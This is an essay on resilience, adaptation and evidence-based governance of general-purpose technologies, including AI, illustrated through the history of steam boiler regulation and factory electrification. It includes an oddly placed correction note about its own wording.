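# Resilience, gradual adaptation and evidence-based governance for transformative technologies

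## What resilience, gradual adaptation and evidence-based governance mean

When a powerful technology arrives, a government can restrict it at the source or let it spread while people build defences against the harm. Restrictions include licences for makers, bans on particular products, and nonproliferation, which limits how many actors can obtain the technology. The alternative relies on resilience, which is roughly a society's capacity to take a shock and carry on, and on the gradual adaptation of habits and institutions. It also relies on evidence-based governance, in which officials make and revise rules according to systematic evidence about harms, benefits and what works. Governments nearly always combine the two approaches, and the disagreement is about how much of each to use and, above all, when.

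The choice is hardest with a general-purpose technology. By the usual definition, which the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave in 1995, such a technology is used across most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Steam power, electricity and computing are the standard examples. Restricting such a technology affects many uses at once, including some that nobody has thought of yet. The technology's effects also arrive slowly, because diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use, can take much longer than invention, so a government that wants to judge the technology by its consequences may have to wait a long time.

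### Too early or too late

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described the problem of timing now known as the Collingridge dilemma. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), quote his formulation. Early in a technology's life a society can still steer it, but knows too little about the harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are plain, control has become "costly and slow". A UCLA Law Review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, restates the dilemma as a tension between knowledge and control. Knowledge covers the risks, the activities that drive them and the mechanism involved, while control requires technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support. Society gains the knowledge through experience with a technology, but that experience also creates firms, workers and customers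 with an interest in keeping things as they are.

The pacing problem is closely related to Collingridge's dilemma. Rules and institutions tend to change more slowly than the technology they govern, even when policymakers know what to do, whereas under Collingridge's dilemma even a legislature that could act overnight would not know what to enact. *Advancing Resilience through Law* (2018) attributes part of the pacing problem to administrative law, which in most countries makes an agency go through long and burdensome procedures every time it changes course. Scholars have proposed more adaptive procedures, but governments had mostly not adopted them when that paper appeared.

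One common response is to regulate sooner. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes and rejects several such calls, including a 2014 plea to regulate artificial intelligence "early and often" and the bioethicist Wendell Wallach's case for "upstream" governance, before a technology becomes entrenched. Collingridge proposed a different remedy, though Genus and Stirling complain that people who cite his dilemma seldom read that far. He wanted decisions that would cost little to correct if they proved wrong. That favours options with low fixed costs, many small units over a few huge ones, and several competing technologies over dependence on one. His case studies of failure included system-built tower blocks, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle, which had long lead times, large units, high capital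 requirements and specialised infrastructure. Mistakes in such projects take years to discover and are very expensive to undo.

In practice, the dilemma is less disabling than its starkest statement suggests, at least for environmental and safety risks over the past forty years or so. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that a novel technology often causes harm through a familiar mechanism, such as smoke or toxic waste. Advocates of control tend to lose at first, then win as the harm grows and engineers show that remedies are feasible. Civil aviation and nuclear power follow another pattern. Their risks are hard to calculate, but they arise in a limited number of standardised machines or plants, which have competent operators and layers of backup.

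The article also identifies harder cases: risks with a newly discovered mechanism, risks that depend on how people and politics respond to the innovation, and technological capabilities that are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined. General-purpose AI seems to fit at least two of these descriptions. Control that lags and then catches up counts as success only if the damage in the meantime is reversible and stops short of sudden collapse.

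### What a resilient system does

The modern use of "resilience" owes a great deal to the ecologist C. S. Holling, who in 1973 distinguished it from stability. Stability is a system's tendency to return to its old equilibrium after a disturbance, while resilience is its ability to absorb change and persist with the relationships that make it up still in place. A system can have one without the other. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's use of the idea, recounts Holling's finding that populations in harsh, variable climates fluctuate but survive, while those in benign, steady climates stay fairly constant in number but cope badly with a chance extreme.

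Later writers have used the word in both senses and several more. Boin, Comfort and Demchak (2010), in *The Rise of Resilience*, a chapter on disasters and crises, find three unsettled disputes:

- Whether resilience shows itself before a shock or after it. Students of disaster ask why Chicago recovered quickly from its great fire while New Orleans struggled after Hurricane Katrina. Students of organisations look for the capacity to notice a disturbance coming and adjust.
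- How severe the shock must be. If only catastrophes count, resilience becomes a property for rare occasions, and if every routine disruption counts, it is a loose synonym for flexibility.
- What state the system should reach afterwards. It might restore its old condition, merely function again, or emerge stronger.

Boin and colleagues define resilience as a social system's capacity to adapt proactively to, and recover from, disturbances that its members perceive as outside the normal range.

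For technology policy, resilience can usefully be defined as the capacity of a society or system to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms. This definition covers the time before a shock as well as the time after. It also leaves room for Holling's distinction, which matters here because societies can rarely return to their old state after a general-purpose technology has spread. No country has gone back to life before electricity. But functions such as safe streets, working hospitals and honest elections can persist under arrangements that may look quite different. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, lists "building societal resilience" under risk management, beside technical safeguards and monitoring.

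### Wildavsky on anticipation and resilience

Wildavsky brought resilience into the study of technological risk with his book *Searching for Safety* (1988), where he contrasted it with anticipation. *Resilience vs. Anticipation* (2007), a repost of a Reason magazine article, reproduces his definitions. Anticipation is control "by a central mind" that predicts dangers and prevents them before they do damage, for instance by forbidding the sale of certain drugs. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers after they appear. His example is a biomedical industry able to create new drugs for new diseases.

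*Risk and Safety*, an encyclopedia article by Aaron and Adam Wildavsky, explains that anticipation requires a great deal of specific knowledge about what will go wrong, how probable it is, and how to prevent it without making matters worse. Resilience requires less prediction and much more growth, along with general resources that people can use to deal with problems they did not foresee, such as wealth, knowledge, energy, communications and organisational capacity.

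From this Wildavsky derived a rule for choosing between anticipation and resilience, which Short (1990) reports in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review of the book. He preferred anticipation only where people can predict the change well and know well what to do about it. If either kind of knowledge is poor, he wanted more resilience and less anticipation, because prevention may then do more harm than good and will forgo benefits that nobody gets to see. He called the usual official attitude "trial without error", a demand that no experiment go ahead until someone can guarantee the result.

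The book is deliberately provocative, but an earlier text is more balanced. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist* written shortly after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, Wildavsky (1979) argued that risk is unavoidable and that the steam engine would never have survived a demand for guarantees. He conceded, however, that leaving everything to resilience "would overload capability for response". He thought a society should guard in advance against the most likely or most dangerous evils and expect to deal with the rest as they came. For energy, that meant a varied supply. He wrote that he would have wanted to limit nuclear power if it had been about to dominate the industry.

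Short accepts much of this but raises two objections. The first concerns Wildavsky's inference from falling death rates that the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Some of the improvement came from scientific study and systematic monitoring of public health, and Short doubts that such monitoring would have developed without a more anticipatory government than Wildavsky wanted. A society's capacity to respond may therefore be partly a product of anticipation. The second objection is that Wildavsky's argument concerns total benefit and total harm and, as he acknowledged, gives little weight to who gets which. People harmed by the errors in somebody else's trial have little reason to be satisfied with the total. This objection seems the more serious, since better data would not remove it.

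### Four approaches, before and after harm

In *Resilience* (2017), the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens treat resilience as a tool alongside older legal ones. They sort the ways of governing a new technology by whether each acts before or after harm, and by whether it lets the technology go ahead.

| | Permissive | Prohibitive |
|---|---|---|
| Before harm | Risk analysis (a new chemical) | Precaution (genetic modification of a flu virus) |
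| After harm | Resilience (artificial intelligence) | Liability (an accident with a self-driving car) |

Risk analysis means using available data to estimate a danger and then reducing that danger to an acceptable level. It works well for ordinary chemicals, which laboratories know how to test. When data are scarce, analysts rely on assumptions, and Marchant and Stevens cite risk estimates for dioxins and furans that differed 1,600-fold despite being drawn from the same experimental evidence.

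Precaution restricts an activity because of anticipated harm, before anyone has demonstrated the harm. Its defenders have mostly not specified how much suspicion should trigger it or what proof should lift it, and it usually leaves out the cost of going without the technology. Liability makes whoever caused an injury pay for it afterwards. It compensates victims, which the other approaches do not, but a worker with lung damage from carbon nanotubes would have to show whose nanotubes did it, perhaps decades later and against a company that no longer exists. (The label "prohibitive" fits liability poorly, since a damages award forbids nothing.)

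Marchant and Stevens use resilience to mean limiting the extent and duration of harm after something goes wrong. When a storm hits a resilient power network, few households lose electricity, and those that do get it back quickly. Resilience measures include backup systems, stockpiles, recall powers, and "kill switches" that disable a harmful device. People have to prepare these measures in advance, although they take effect only after a failure. Marchant and Stevens want a mixture of all four approaches, and they acknowledge that serious and irreversible risks make the case for precaution much stronger.

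That exception is relevant to their own example of AI, which they assigned to resilience in 2017 because they judged its gravest risks "diffuse and distant". Nine years later, Bengio and colleagues report that some risks of general-purpose AI are already causing documented harm, while others remain uncertain but could be severe. Assigning AI to resilience therefore needs a new argument, and the recent proposal to centre AI policy on resilience is an attempt to provide one. By contrast, *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats* uses AI as an example of a poorly understood threat for which lowering the probability may work better than raising resilience.

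### One phishing attack, five stages

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of where a society can intervene on the path to harm from AI. It divides that path into development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact, and traces a single attack through these stages.

A company develops a general-purpose model that writes fluent messages, and the model becomes available to the public. A criminal uses it to automate spear phishing (deceptive emails tailored to particular people) against staff at an arms manufacturer. The initial harm occurs when the emails work and the criminal gains access to sensitive files. The impact comes later, when the criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns to exploit its weaknesses, and people die as a result.

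Measures at the first two stages are capability-modifying interventions, because they change which capabilities exist or who gets them. The company could train the model to refuse such requests, release it in stages, or cut off customers who break the rules. Measures at later stages are adaptation, meaning changes in society that reduce the expected harm without changing what the technology can do or who has it. Bernardi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of adaptation.

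- **Avoidance** makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. The manufacturer can keep names and contact details of staff out of easy reach, and the state can make punishment credible.
- **Defence** accepts that the emails will come and tries to make them fail. Staff can have training and warning tools, and the most sensitive files can be open to very few people, and then only with a colleague's approval.
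- **Remedy** accepts that the thief gets in and limits what follows. The company can keep false documents among the real ones. The government can weaken the incentives for its engineers to go and work for the foreign buyer, who may need their unwritten knowledge to make sense of the files.

A measure's category depends on the stage at which it takes effect, not on when it is adopted. The threat of punishment counts as avoidance, even though courts punish criminals after the crime. The false documents are a remedy, although they have to be on the server before the theft. Placing a measure in a category does not imply that it works.

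They argue for paying more attention to the later stages partly because capabilities become cheaper. By one estimate, the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for about a tenth of that. As more people can afford a given capability, regulators and safeguards will constrain a smaller share of them. Restrictions also limit legitimate uses. A model with no knowledge of virology is less useful to medical students as well as to terrorists.

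The two kinds of measure can still support each other. A staged release lengthens the adaptation buffer, the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. Defenders who get the strongest systems early can use that time to find and repair weaknesses. Whether they benefit depends on the offence-defence balance, which is whether the capability helps attackers or defenders more.

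### Adaptation as a repeated cycle

Some adaptation happens by itself, as when pedestrians learn to look out for cars. Bernardi and colleagues think most of it benefits from planning, and they describe adaptation as a cycle. People identify and assess a risk, identify and assess possible responses, then carry out the chosen response and measure its effect, which starts the next round. They use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to keep performing this cycle. Marchant and Stevens use the word more narrowly, to mean recovery after harm.

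The cycle can stall at any point. The necessary response may not have been invented yet, as was once the case with the airbag. Or the people able to act may know the danger and still do little. The harm from smoking was widely understood decades before measures to reduce it were introduced. Bernardi and colleagues also worry that some harms will become permanent while the cycle is still under way.

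The paper borrows its distinction between adaptation and capability modification from climate policy. Cutting carbon dioxide emissions addresses climate change at its source, as limiting AI capabilities would for harms from AI, while climate adaptation reduces the damage from the warming that still happens. Few people in climate policy think the whole budget should go to one or the other, and a 2023 OECD estimate put adaptation at 27% of climate finance. The paper acknowledges that the comparison is limited, because scientists understand how emissions and cigarettes cause harm, whereas AI's role in a given harm is often indirect and hard to trace. That makes the first step of the cycle, finding out what is going wrong, unusually difficult.

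### Evidence before action, and action for evidence

"Evidence-based governance" has two meanings that lead to nearly opposite policies. The first is that a government should have good evidence of harm before it restricts anything. This puts the burden of proof on the regulator, whereas precaution puts it on the developer. The second is that a government should act early to obtain evidence. An evidence-seeking policy is a rule intended mainly to produce evidence, such as a duty to report incidents, disclose tests or admit auditors.

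Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for AI, in which capabilities advance quickly while evidence about risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. This is a version of Collingridge's dilemma that emphasizes data.

Evidence-seeking rules ease the dilemma but do not remove it. They are most justified when the developer holds most of the relevant information. If lawmakers wait for proof that only the company can produce, the company has little reason to look for it. A reporting duty addresses this problem with less burden than a ban, and the government can drop it if the reports reveal little of concern. But reporting does not by itself prevent injuries, and someone still has to decide how much evidence justifies the next step, a question now at issue in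 debates over frontier AI laws.

It also matters who produces the evidence. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge believed that experts were likely to disagree and were often advocates. He thought the danger lay in unequal funding, in a few authorities dominating a field, and in secrecy that shields key facts from criticism. Rules based on the evidence will reflect these distortions.

One can test all these ideas against the history of a technology by asking the same questions about each case. What harm occurred, and could anyone reverse it? What evidence existed at the time, and who produced it? Which institution did people invent in response, whether an inspectorate, an insurer, a code or a court? How long did the adaptation take? Who was harmed in the meantime? Wildavsky wrote in 1979, "Pioneers pay the costs of premature development". The people harmed were often passengers, neighbours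 and children.

*Correction to the last sentence before "Four approaches, before and after harm", which contains a slip: it should read "This objection about fairness is the more serious, since better data would not remove it."*

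## Steam boilers: from explosions to inspection, insurance and engineering codes

The steam boiler was one of the first machines whose failure could kill dozens of people at once. A fire heats water in a closed vessel, where pressure keeps the water liquid well above its ordinary boiling point. If the shell tears, the pressure drops and a good part of the water turns to steam almost instantly. Eighteenth-century boilers seldom burst, because their owners rarely worked them above 10 pounds per square inch. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* dates the start of the problem to soon after 1800, when Richard Trevithick and other engineers went above 30 pounds.

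### Why boilers burst, and why people disagreed about it

Many explosions had mundane causes, such as bad construction and ignorant handling. A safety valve releases steam when the pressure gets too high, but British boiler-minders sometimes put bricks on the valve to get more pressure. One factory inspector doubted that even one engine man in ten understood the pressure he was working at. He knew of a 12-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers.

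The main danger on American river steamboats was low water in the boilers. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, explain that the pumps feeding the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so they stopped when the boat did. Crews kept the fires going at the landing to save time, the water level sank, and the fire weakened the uncovered metal. Most steamboat explosions therefore happened at or near a dock.

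Rivermen knew that low water in a boiler and explosions went together, but they did not know why. One popular theory held that water touching red-hot plates split into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen then exploded. Another held that fresh water pumped into an overheated boiler flashed into steam and burst it. Many western steamboat men also believed that only a sudden jump in pressure could cause an explosion. The dispute mattered in practice because a limit on pressure would do little good if hydrogen was the cause. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a Harvard student paper on the steamboat laws, lists this disagreement among the reasons Congress was slow to act, along with opposition from owners and doubts about its constitutional powers.

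### The Franklin Institute's experiments

In February 1830 the steamboat *Helen McGregor* blew up at Memphis and killed perhaps 60 people. The House of Representatives asked the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to investigate boiler accidents. Ingham then read in a newspaper that the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, was already studying them but had no money for experiments, and he offered to pay. Alexander Dallas Bache, the scientist who supervised the work, drew up a list of tests that would cost about $1,500. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls this the first time the federal government advanced funds for private research.

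Bache's group built a small glass boiler with brass ends, fitted with thermometers and gauges, and a larger iron one set in a brick furnace. They then tested the theories one by one.

- **Explosive gas.** The group showed that water did not decompose into hydrogen and oxygen inside a boiler.
- **Flashing water.** When they injected water into a boiler full of overheated steam, the pressure fell, and the more water they added, the further it fell.
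- **Sudden pressure.** In an abandoned quarry they raised the pressure in a boiler gradually until it exploded. A slow rise proved as deadly as a quick one.

They also examined the fusible plugs that French law required on steamboats, which contained an alloy designed to melt at a set temperature and release steam or sound an alarm. The group found that steam pressure could force some of the metals out of the alloy, making the plug less reliable, so Bache proposed enclosing the alloy in a tube. Meanwhile Walter Johnson, a chemist and inventor, built a machine to measure the strength of iron and copper at high temperatures.

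The Institute delivered its reports in 1836 and 1837. It recommended inspection and certification, minimum standards for safety devices, operating procedures and staff, and penalties for breaking the rules. The experiments were good value, but hardly anyone on the rivers heard about them. The report appeared serially in the Institute's journal, but the printer made only 500 separate copies. Langlois and colleagues recount that confusion about the causes of explosions persisted until at least 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of long extracts.

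### The laws of 1838 and 1852

Congress did little with the recommendations until April 1838, when the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. The law that followed was the first federal safety regulation in the United States, but it was weak. Federal judges appointed inspectors, who had to examine boilers twice a year, but the law gave them no criteria. An inspector's only income was the $5 that the boat's owner paid for each inspection. This created a conflict of interest, which audits of AI developers also have to avoid. Many inspections were perfunctory and some were fraudulent. Even an honest inspector could learn very little about a boiler's strength just by looking at it.

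The 1838 law otherwise relied on the courts. It made an explosion prima facie evidence of negligence, which the owner had to rebut, and exposed negligent employees to manslaughter charges. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages.

In 1852 Congress created the Steamboat Inspection Service, which took over the inspection of passenger boats. Its inspectors tested each boiler every year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. Water barely compresses, so a weak boiler can fail this test without exploding. The inspectors also licensed engineers and pilots and could order changes at any time. The law limited working pressure to 110 pounds per square inch and required an adequate water supply, iron plate stamped according to quality, and a safety valve in a locked case. Western owners wanted a new inspection system, partly so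 that the government would pay for it. They also persuaded Congress to drop the presumption of negligence.

One government initiative under the new law went badly. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes the Evans safety guard, a device that used a fusible alloy to warn of danger in the boiler. The Treasury had put guards on hundreds of steamboats by 1855, but they apparently did not work well. The engineers who had to use them called them "intolerable nuisances", and their resistance ended the use of the guards by the early 1860s. The pressure test set a result that a boiler had to achieve and let its builder decide how, whereas the Treasury had promoted a particular device.

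### What brought the deaths down

The historian John G. Burke argued in 1966 that an unregulated system had failed and that increasingly enlightened federal regulation replaced it. The toll was certainly large. By another historian's estimate, boiler explosions on steamboats killed some 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848. But river traffic was growing very fast, so counts of the dead say little about how dangerous a journey was. Langlois and colleagues therefore estimated explosions and deaths per mile travelled on the western rivers. Multiplying their yearly rates by their traffic figures gives these totals:

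| Period | Explosions | Deaths | Million person-miles per explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 17 | 88 | 26 |
| 1845–52 | 103 | 1,191 | 117 |
| 1853–60 | 47 | 578 | 442 |

The rate of explosions fell by roughly three quarters before the 1852 law, and by roughly three quarters again after it. Burke's account does not easily explain the first decline. Langlois and colleagues attribute it to many small improvements by mechanics and boilermakers, and possibly to a shift in ownership from large groups of part-owners to single owners, who have more reason to train and supervise a crew.

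Better equipment also makes the second decline harder to interpret. Just before 1852, steamboats widely adopted the "doctor pump", which dealt with the main cause of low water because it could feed the boilers while the boat stood still. Clearer glass water gauges and wrought-iron boiler ends arrived at about the same time.

The statistical analysis still suggests that the 1852 law did much to reduce explosions, although the 1838 law had no detectable effect. The trend before 1852 implies about 131 explosions on the western rivers from 1853 to 1860, but only 47 occurred. At around twelve deaths per explosion, the difference is roughly a thousand lives. However, the explosion rate rose relative to the prediction, from less than a quarter of it in 1853 to more than half in 1860. The law seems to have brought forward some safety improvements that would have come later anyway. Eight years of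 data after the law are too few to separate its effect cleanly from that of the new pumps.

Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have mattered more than federal regulation. Their figures give this little direct support, since they found no significant break in the trend at 1848 or 1850, before and after the Franklin Institute's results were widely reprinted. The research may have mattered mainly because legislators used it to decide what to require.

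They also compare the danger with that of later transport. In the eight years to 1852, exploding boilers killed about 0.1 people per million person-miles. American cars killed about as many per million vehicle-miles in the mid-1940s, some two decades before federal car safety regulation. (The units differ, and the steamboat figure leaves out fires, collisions and sinkings.)

### Inspection by association and by insurer

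Britain regulated boilers on trains and passenger steamships but not in factories. Recorded deaths from stationary boilers rose from 209 in the 1840s to 710 in the 1860s, partly because there were more boilers and better records. The victims included eight children who were crushed in their school playground when a bobbin factory collapsed.

In 1855 the engineer William Fairbairn and a group of Manchester steam users founded an association to inspect its members' boilers. Members paid £2 to join and 30 shillings a year per boiler, and they did not have to follow the inspectors' advice. Fairbairn wanted both to prevent explosions and to remove "any pretence for Government inspection". He invited 635 steam users, but only 271 had joined at the start.

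Some owners did not join the association because it offered no compensation if an inspected boiler burst. Rival companies began selling inspection and insurance together in 1859. The association objected that insurance would make owners careless, an early statement of what economists call moral hazard. But it was losing business, and in 1864 it adopted a financial guarantee that was effectively insurance.

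The American version began with a discussion club in Hartford, Connecticut, whose members reasoned that insurance would give owners an incentive to accept inspections and would guarantee the quality of those inspections. They founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company in 1866. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* shows that the company had 2,500 boilers under its care by April 1869.

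An insurer that pays for burst boilers has a reason to find the weak ones first. It also sees far more boilers than any mill owner, who might never witness an explosion. In November 1889 alone, Hartford Steam Boiler's inspectors visited 9,204 boilers. The company's magazine, *The Locomotive*, reported that they found 8,746 defects, called 681 of them dangerous, and judged 36 boilers unfit for further use. The inspectors sorted defects by type, such as corrosion, fractured plates, defective riveting and overloaded safety valves. The magazine also kept a numbered list of explosions around the country, with the place, the type of engine and the casualties.

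With such records an insurer can see which defects are common and which tend to precede an explosion. It then has both the information and the incentive to make sound construction a condition of cover, and it can use the next year's inspections and claims to check whether the condition helped. According to the company history of HSB, as the firm is now called, its "Hartford Standards" quickly became the specifications for boiler design, manufacture and maintenance.

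This incentive has limits, several of which appeared in Britain. An insurer has a financial reason to prevent a loss only up to the sum insured. British owners often bought a policy for a nominal amount, perhaps £100, to get a cheap inspection, and with so little at stake the insurer sometimes did not inspect. Insurers could refuse to renew a policy but could not condemn a boiler, and some owners kept using rejected boilers, occasionally with disastrous results. In 1870 private bodies inspected fewer than 20,000 of Britain's 100,000 to 200,000 boilers, and these may well have belonged to the more careful owners. Insurance also did little for injured workers. One boiler-maker told a parliamentary committee that "nobody seems to suffer very much except those who are hurt by the explosion", and injured workers faced great obstacles in court.

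The private inspectors also had political influence. When three MPs proposed compulsory inspection in 1869, an insurance company's directors went to London to lobby against it, and the bill lapsed without a debate. A committee of MPs, whose chairman also sat on the Manchester association's committee, then rejected compulsory inspection, arguing that it would weaken owners' sense of responsibility. In 1882 Parliament passed the Boiler Explosions Act, an evidence-seeking policy that required owners to report explosions and let the Board of Trade, a government department, investigate them. The Act did not require owners to have their boilers inspected.

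By then the death toll was already falling, from an average of 71 a year in the 1860s to 40 in 1881. Bartrip lists several possible reasons, including stronger steel, better riveting, private inspection and improved medical care, and does not claim to know how much each contributed.

### From Brockton to the boiler code

On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The building collapsed and caught fire, and 58 people died. The insurer Hartford had covered and inspected the boiler since 1891. Its inspector had examined the boiler internally in December 1904 and pronounced it perfectly safe.

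Hartford published its explanation the following month, in an article reprinted online as *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (2010). The boiler had lap joints, in which overlapping curved plates are riveted together. A crack can start on the hidden surface between the plates and run deep into the metal before there is a leak or any visible sign. The boiler's fusible plug had not melted, which was evidence against low water, the usual suspected cause. Hartford had an interest in showing that its inspector could not have found the crack, but state inspectors and rival insurers' inspectors said the same at the inquest. The district attorney put the moral responsibility on whoever had devised this type of boiler.

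Insurers already knew of the danger. *Steam*, a handbook on boilers, reports that Hartford's inspectors had found 24,944 fractures at or near the seams or along the rivets, 11,259 of them already dangerous. Insurers could use such records to identify a bad joint, but they could not make every manufacturer stop using it. Brockton also showed that more careful inspection would not be enough, because boilers had to be built differently.

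A second explosion, at Lynn in December 1906, further damaged confidence in lap joints. Massachusetts set up a Board of Boiler Rules. According to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), the board's brief first document set pressure limits and included guidelines for plugs and rivets. Manufacturers then faced the prospect of different rules in every state. In 1911 ASME's president, who also ran a boiler company, proposed a common code. According to ASME, volunteers from manufacturers, boiler users and government agencies worked on it, and a former member of the Massachusetts board chaired the committee. In 1915 ASME published the first edition, which was dated 1914 and had 114 small pages.

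An engineering society cannot compel anyone to follow its code, so the code became binding only where legislators adopted it. South Carolina was the last state to pass a boiler law, in 2005, after 20 attempts over 30 years. The National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, which campaigned for the law, attributes the delay to opposition from commercial users and a lack of accident statistics. The state had no statistics because no law required anyone to report accidents. The act requires new boilers to meet the ASME code or another nationally recognised one, and it accepts an insurer's certificate as proof of inspection. The state can therefore compel compliance, which Victorian insurers could not, and insurers can still do much of the inspecting.

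### How much of the delay was necessary

Boilers are a good case for learning by trial and error. Nobody in 1810 could have written the code of 1915, and engineers discovered the weakness of lap joints only after years of using them in large numbers. Wildavsky was surely right about the steam engine. An explosion could destroy a boat or a factory, but the harm was local, so other people could study the wreckage and build something better. Legislators in 2005 were still relying on the resulting institutions of inspection, insurance and an engineering code.

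This argument justifies the time people needed to learn why boilers exploded, but much less of the time they took to act on that knowledge. The Franklin Institute had disproved the main false theories by 1836, but an effective law came only 16 years later, in 1852. Langlois and colleagues' figures imply that nearly 2,000 people died in boiler explosions on the western rivers from 1837 to 1852. An earlier law would not have saved all of them, since good pumps and gauges came late and trained engineers were scarce. But two of the most useful measures in the 1852 law, testing boilers under pressure and locking a safety valve, needed no new invention. A panel in Philadelphia had recommended both in 1817, and the state legislature had ignored it.

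## Electricity in factories and telephone exchanges: slow adoption and displaced workers

American factories began using electric motors in 1883, but output per hour of work grew slowly until about 1919, then rose by almost three-quarters in a decade. During that decade, AT&T began replacing its telephone operators with mechanical switches. Inspectors and engineering codes could help prevent injuries from boiler explosions, but they could not have prevented the loss of the operators' jobs.

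The factories are a useful case for judging how long a general-purpose technology takes to produce benefits, and the telephone exchanges for seeing who loses while it spreads. AI raises both questions again, but the evidence on it is newer and much less settled.

### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In a typical factory of 1880, a single steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. It turned iron or steel "line shafts", usually three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and from there to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafting. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, uses engineers' journals to reconstruct the drawbacks of this system. All the shafting turned all day, however few machines were in use. A breakdown could stop the whole plant. Belts ran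 between floors through holes that also let fire spread. By estimates made at the time, turning the shafts alone took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power.

At first, owners put an electric motor where the steam engine had been. At the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts, and another drove 500. The mill could now draw on a hydroelectric plant upriver, but nothing changed on the factory floor. Owners saw this as an improvement because it changed only the power source of a system they already knew how to run, though it seems unimaginative in hindsight. One shoe factory in Maine was still running this way in 1962.

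Factories next divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady had 43 motors spread over perhaps 40 shops, and managers could shut down any shop that had no work. This arrangement, called "group drive", typically saved 20 to 25% of the coal. However, fuel for generating electricity was only about 0.5 to 3% of the total cost of making a product, so even the better savings came to less than 1% of costs. This is the simplest explanation of why factories gained so little at first.

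The large gains came from putting a motor on each machine, an arrangement called "unit drive". Together, the motors needed five to seven times the capacity of a group motor, because each had to handle its own machine's peak load. But without shafts overhead, a manager could arrange the machines in the order of the work instead of in rows, and cranes could travel anywhere in the building. Workers had better light and cleaner air, machines ran at steadier speeds, and a firm could add a department without rehanging any shafting. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power.

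In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that when factories electrified, output often rose by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workforce. These figures were manufacturers' own estimates, from firms that had chosen to electrify, so they are probably too high. Even so, the estimated gains are far larger than any saving on coal.

The table combines two sets of figures from Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, an earlier and longer version of the same research. In the productivity columns, the 1879 level equals 100.

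| Year | Electric share of power for driving machinery | Output per hour of labour | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

By 1919 electric motors supplied more than half of factory power, yet output per hour had risen by only 12% in the previous ten years. Over the next decade it rose by 72%. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for forty years, also began to rise.

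Unit drive spread slowly. Few manufacturers would scrap working equipment, so the new layouts mostly came with new buildings. Toolmakers were still designing machines for belts and pulleys, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted just 30% of their product line. Electricity was also hard to buy. In 1909 factories generated the current for 64% of their motor capacity themselves, and most of the capacity did not run on power from utilities until the following decade.

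The utilities also did some of the teaching. In 1905 Detroit Edison began lending motors to manufacturers and giving them free engineering help to install the motors properly. It did this to sell electricity, but it also gave small firms expertise they could not have afforded.

### What economists dispute about the delay

The economist Paul David made this history famous in 1990 with an article called *The Dynamo and the Computer*. He wanted to explain why measured productivity was growing disappointingly slowly even though computers were improving quickly and spreading everywhere. David imagined an observer in 1900 looking back on twenty years of the electrical age. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* recounts that only 3% of American homes then had electric lighting, and motors supplied less than 5% of factory power. Such an observer might have found electricity disappointing too. David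 argued that the gain had to wait until firms had replaced their old plants and learned how to organise new ones.

Nine years later David qualified his argument. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, call a purely technological explanation "inadequate". Total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for some three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. They attribute the jump to electrification coinciding with a separate change in the labour market. European immigration had averaged over a million people a year before 1914, until the war and then new laws cut it off. By the 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often.

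Electricity still plays a large part in this account. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Industries that electrified more also tended to get more from their capital. But electricity prices fell partly for political reasons, because regional utilities had largely escaped regulation by town governments and could build bigger networks.

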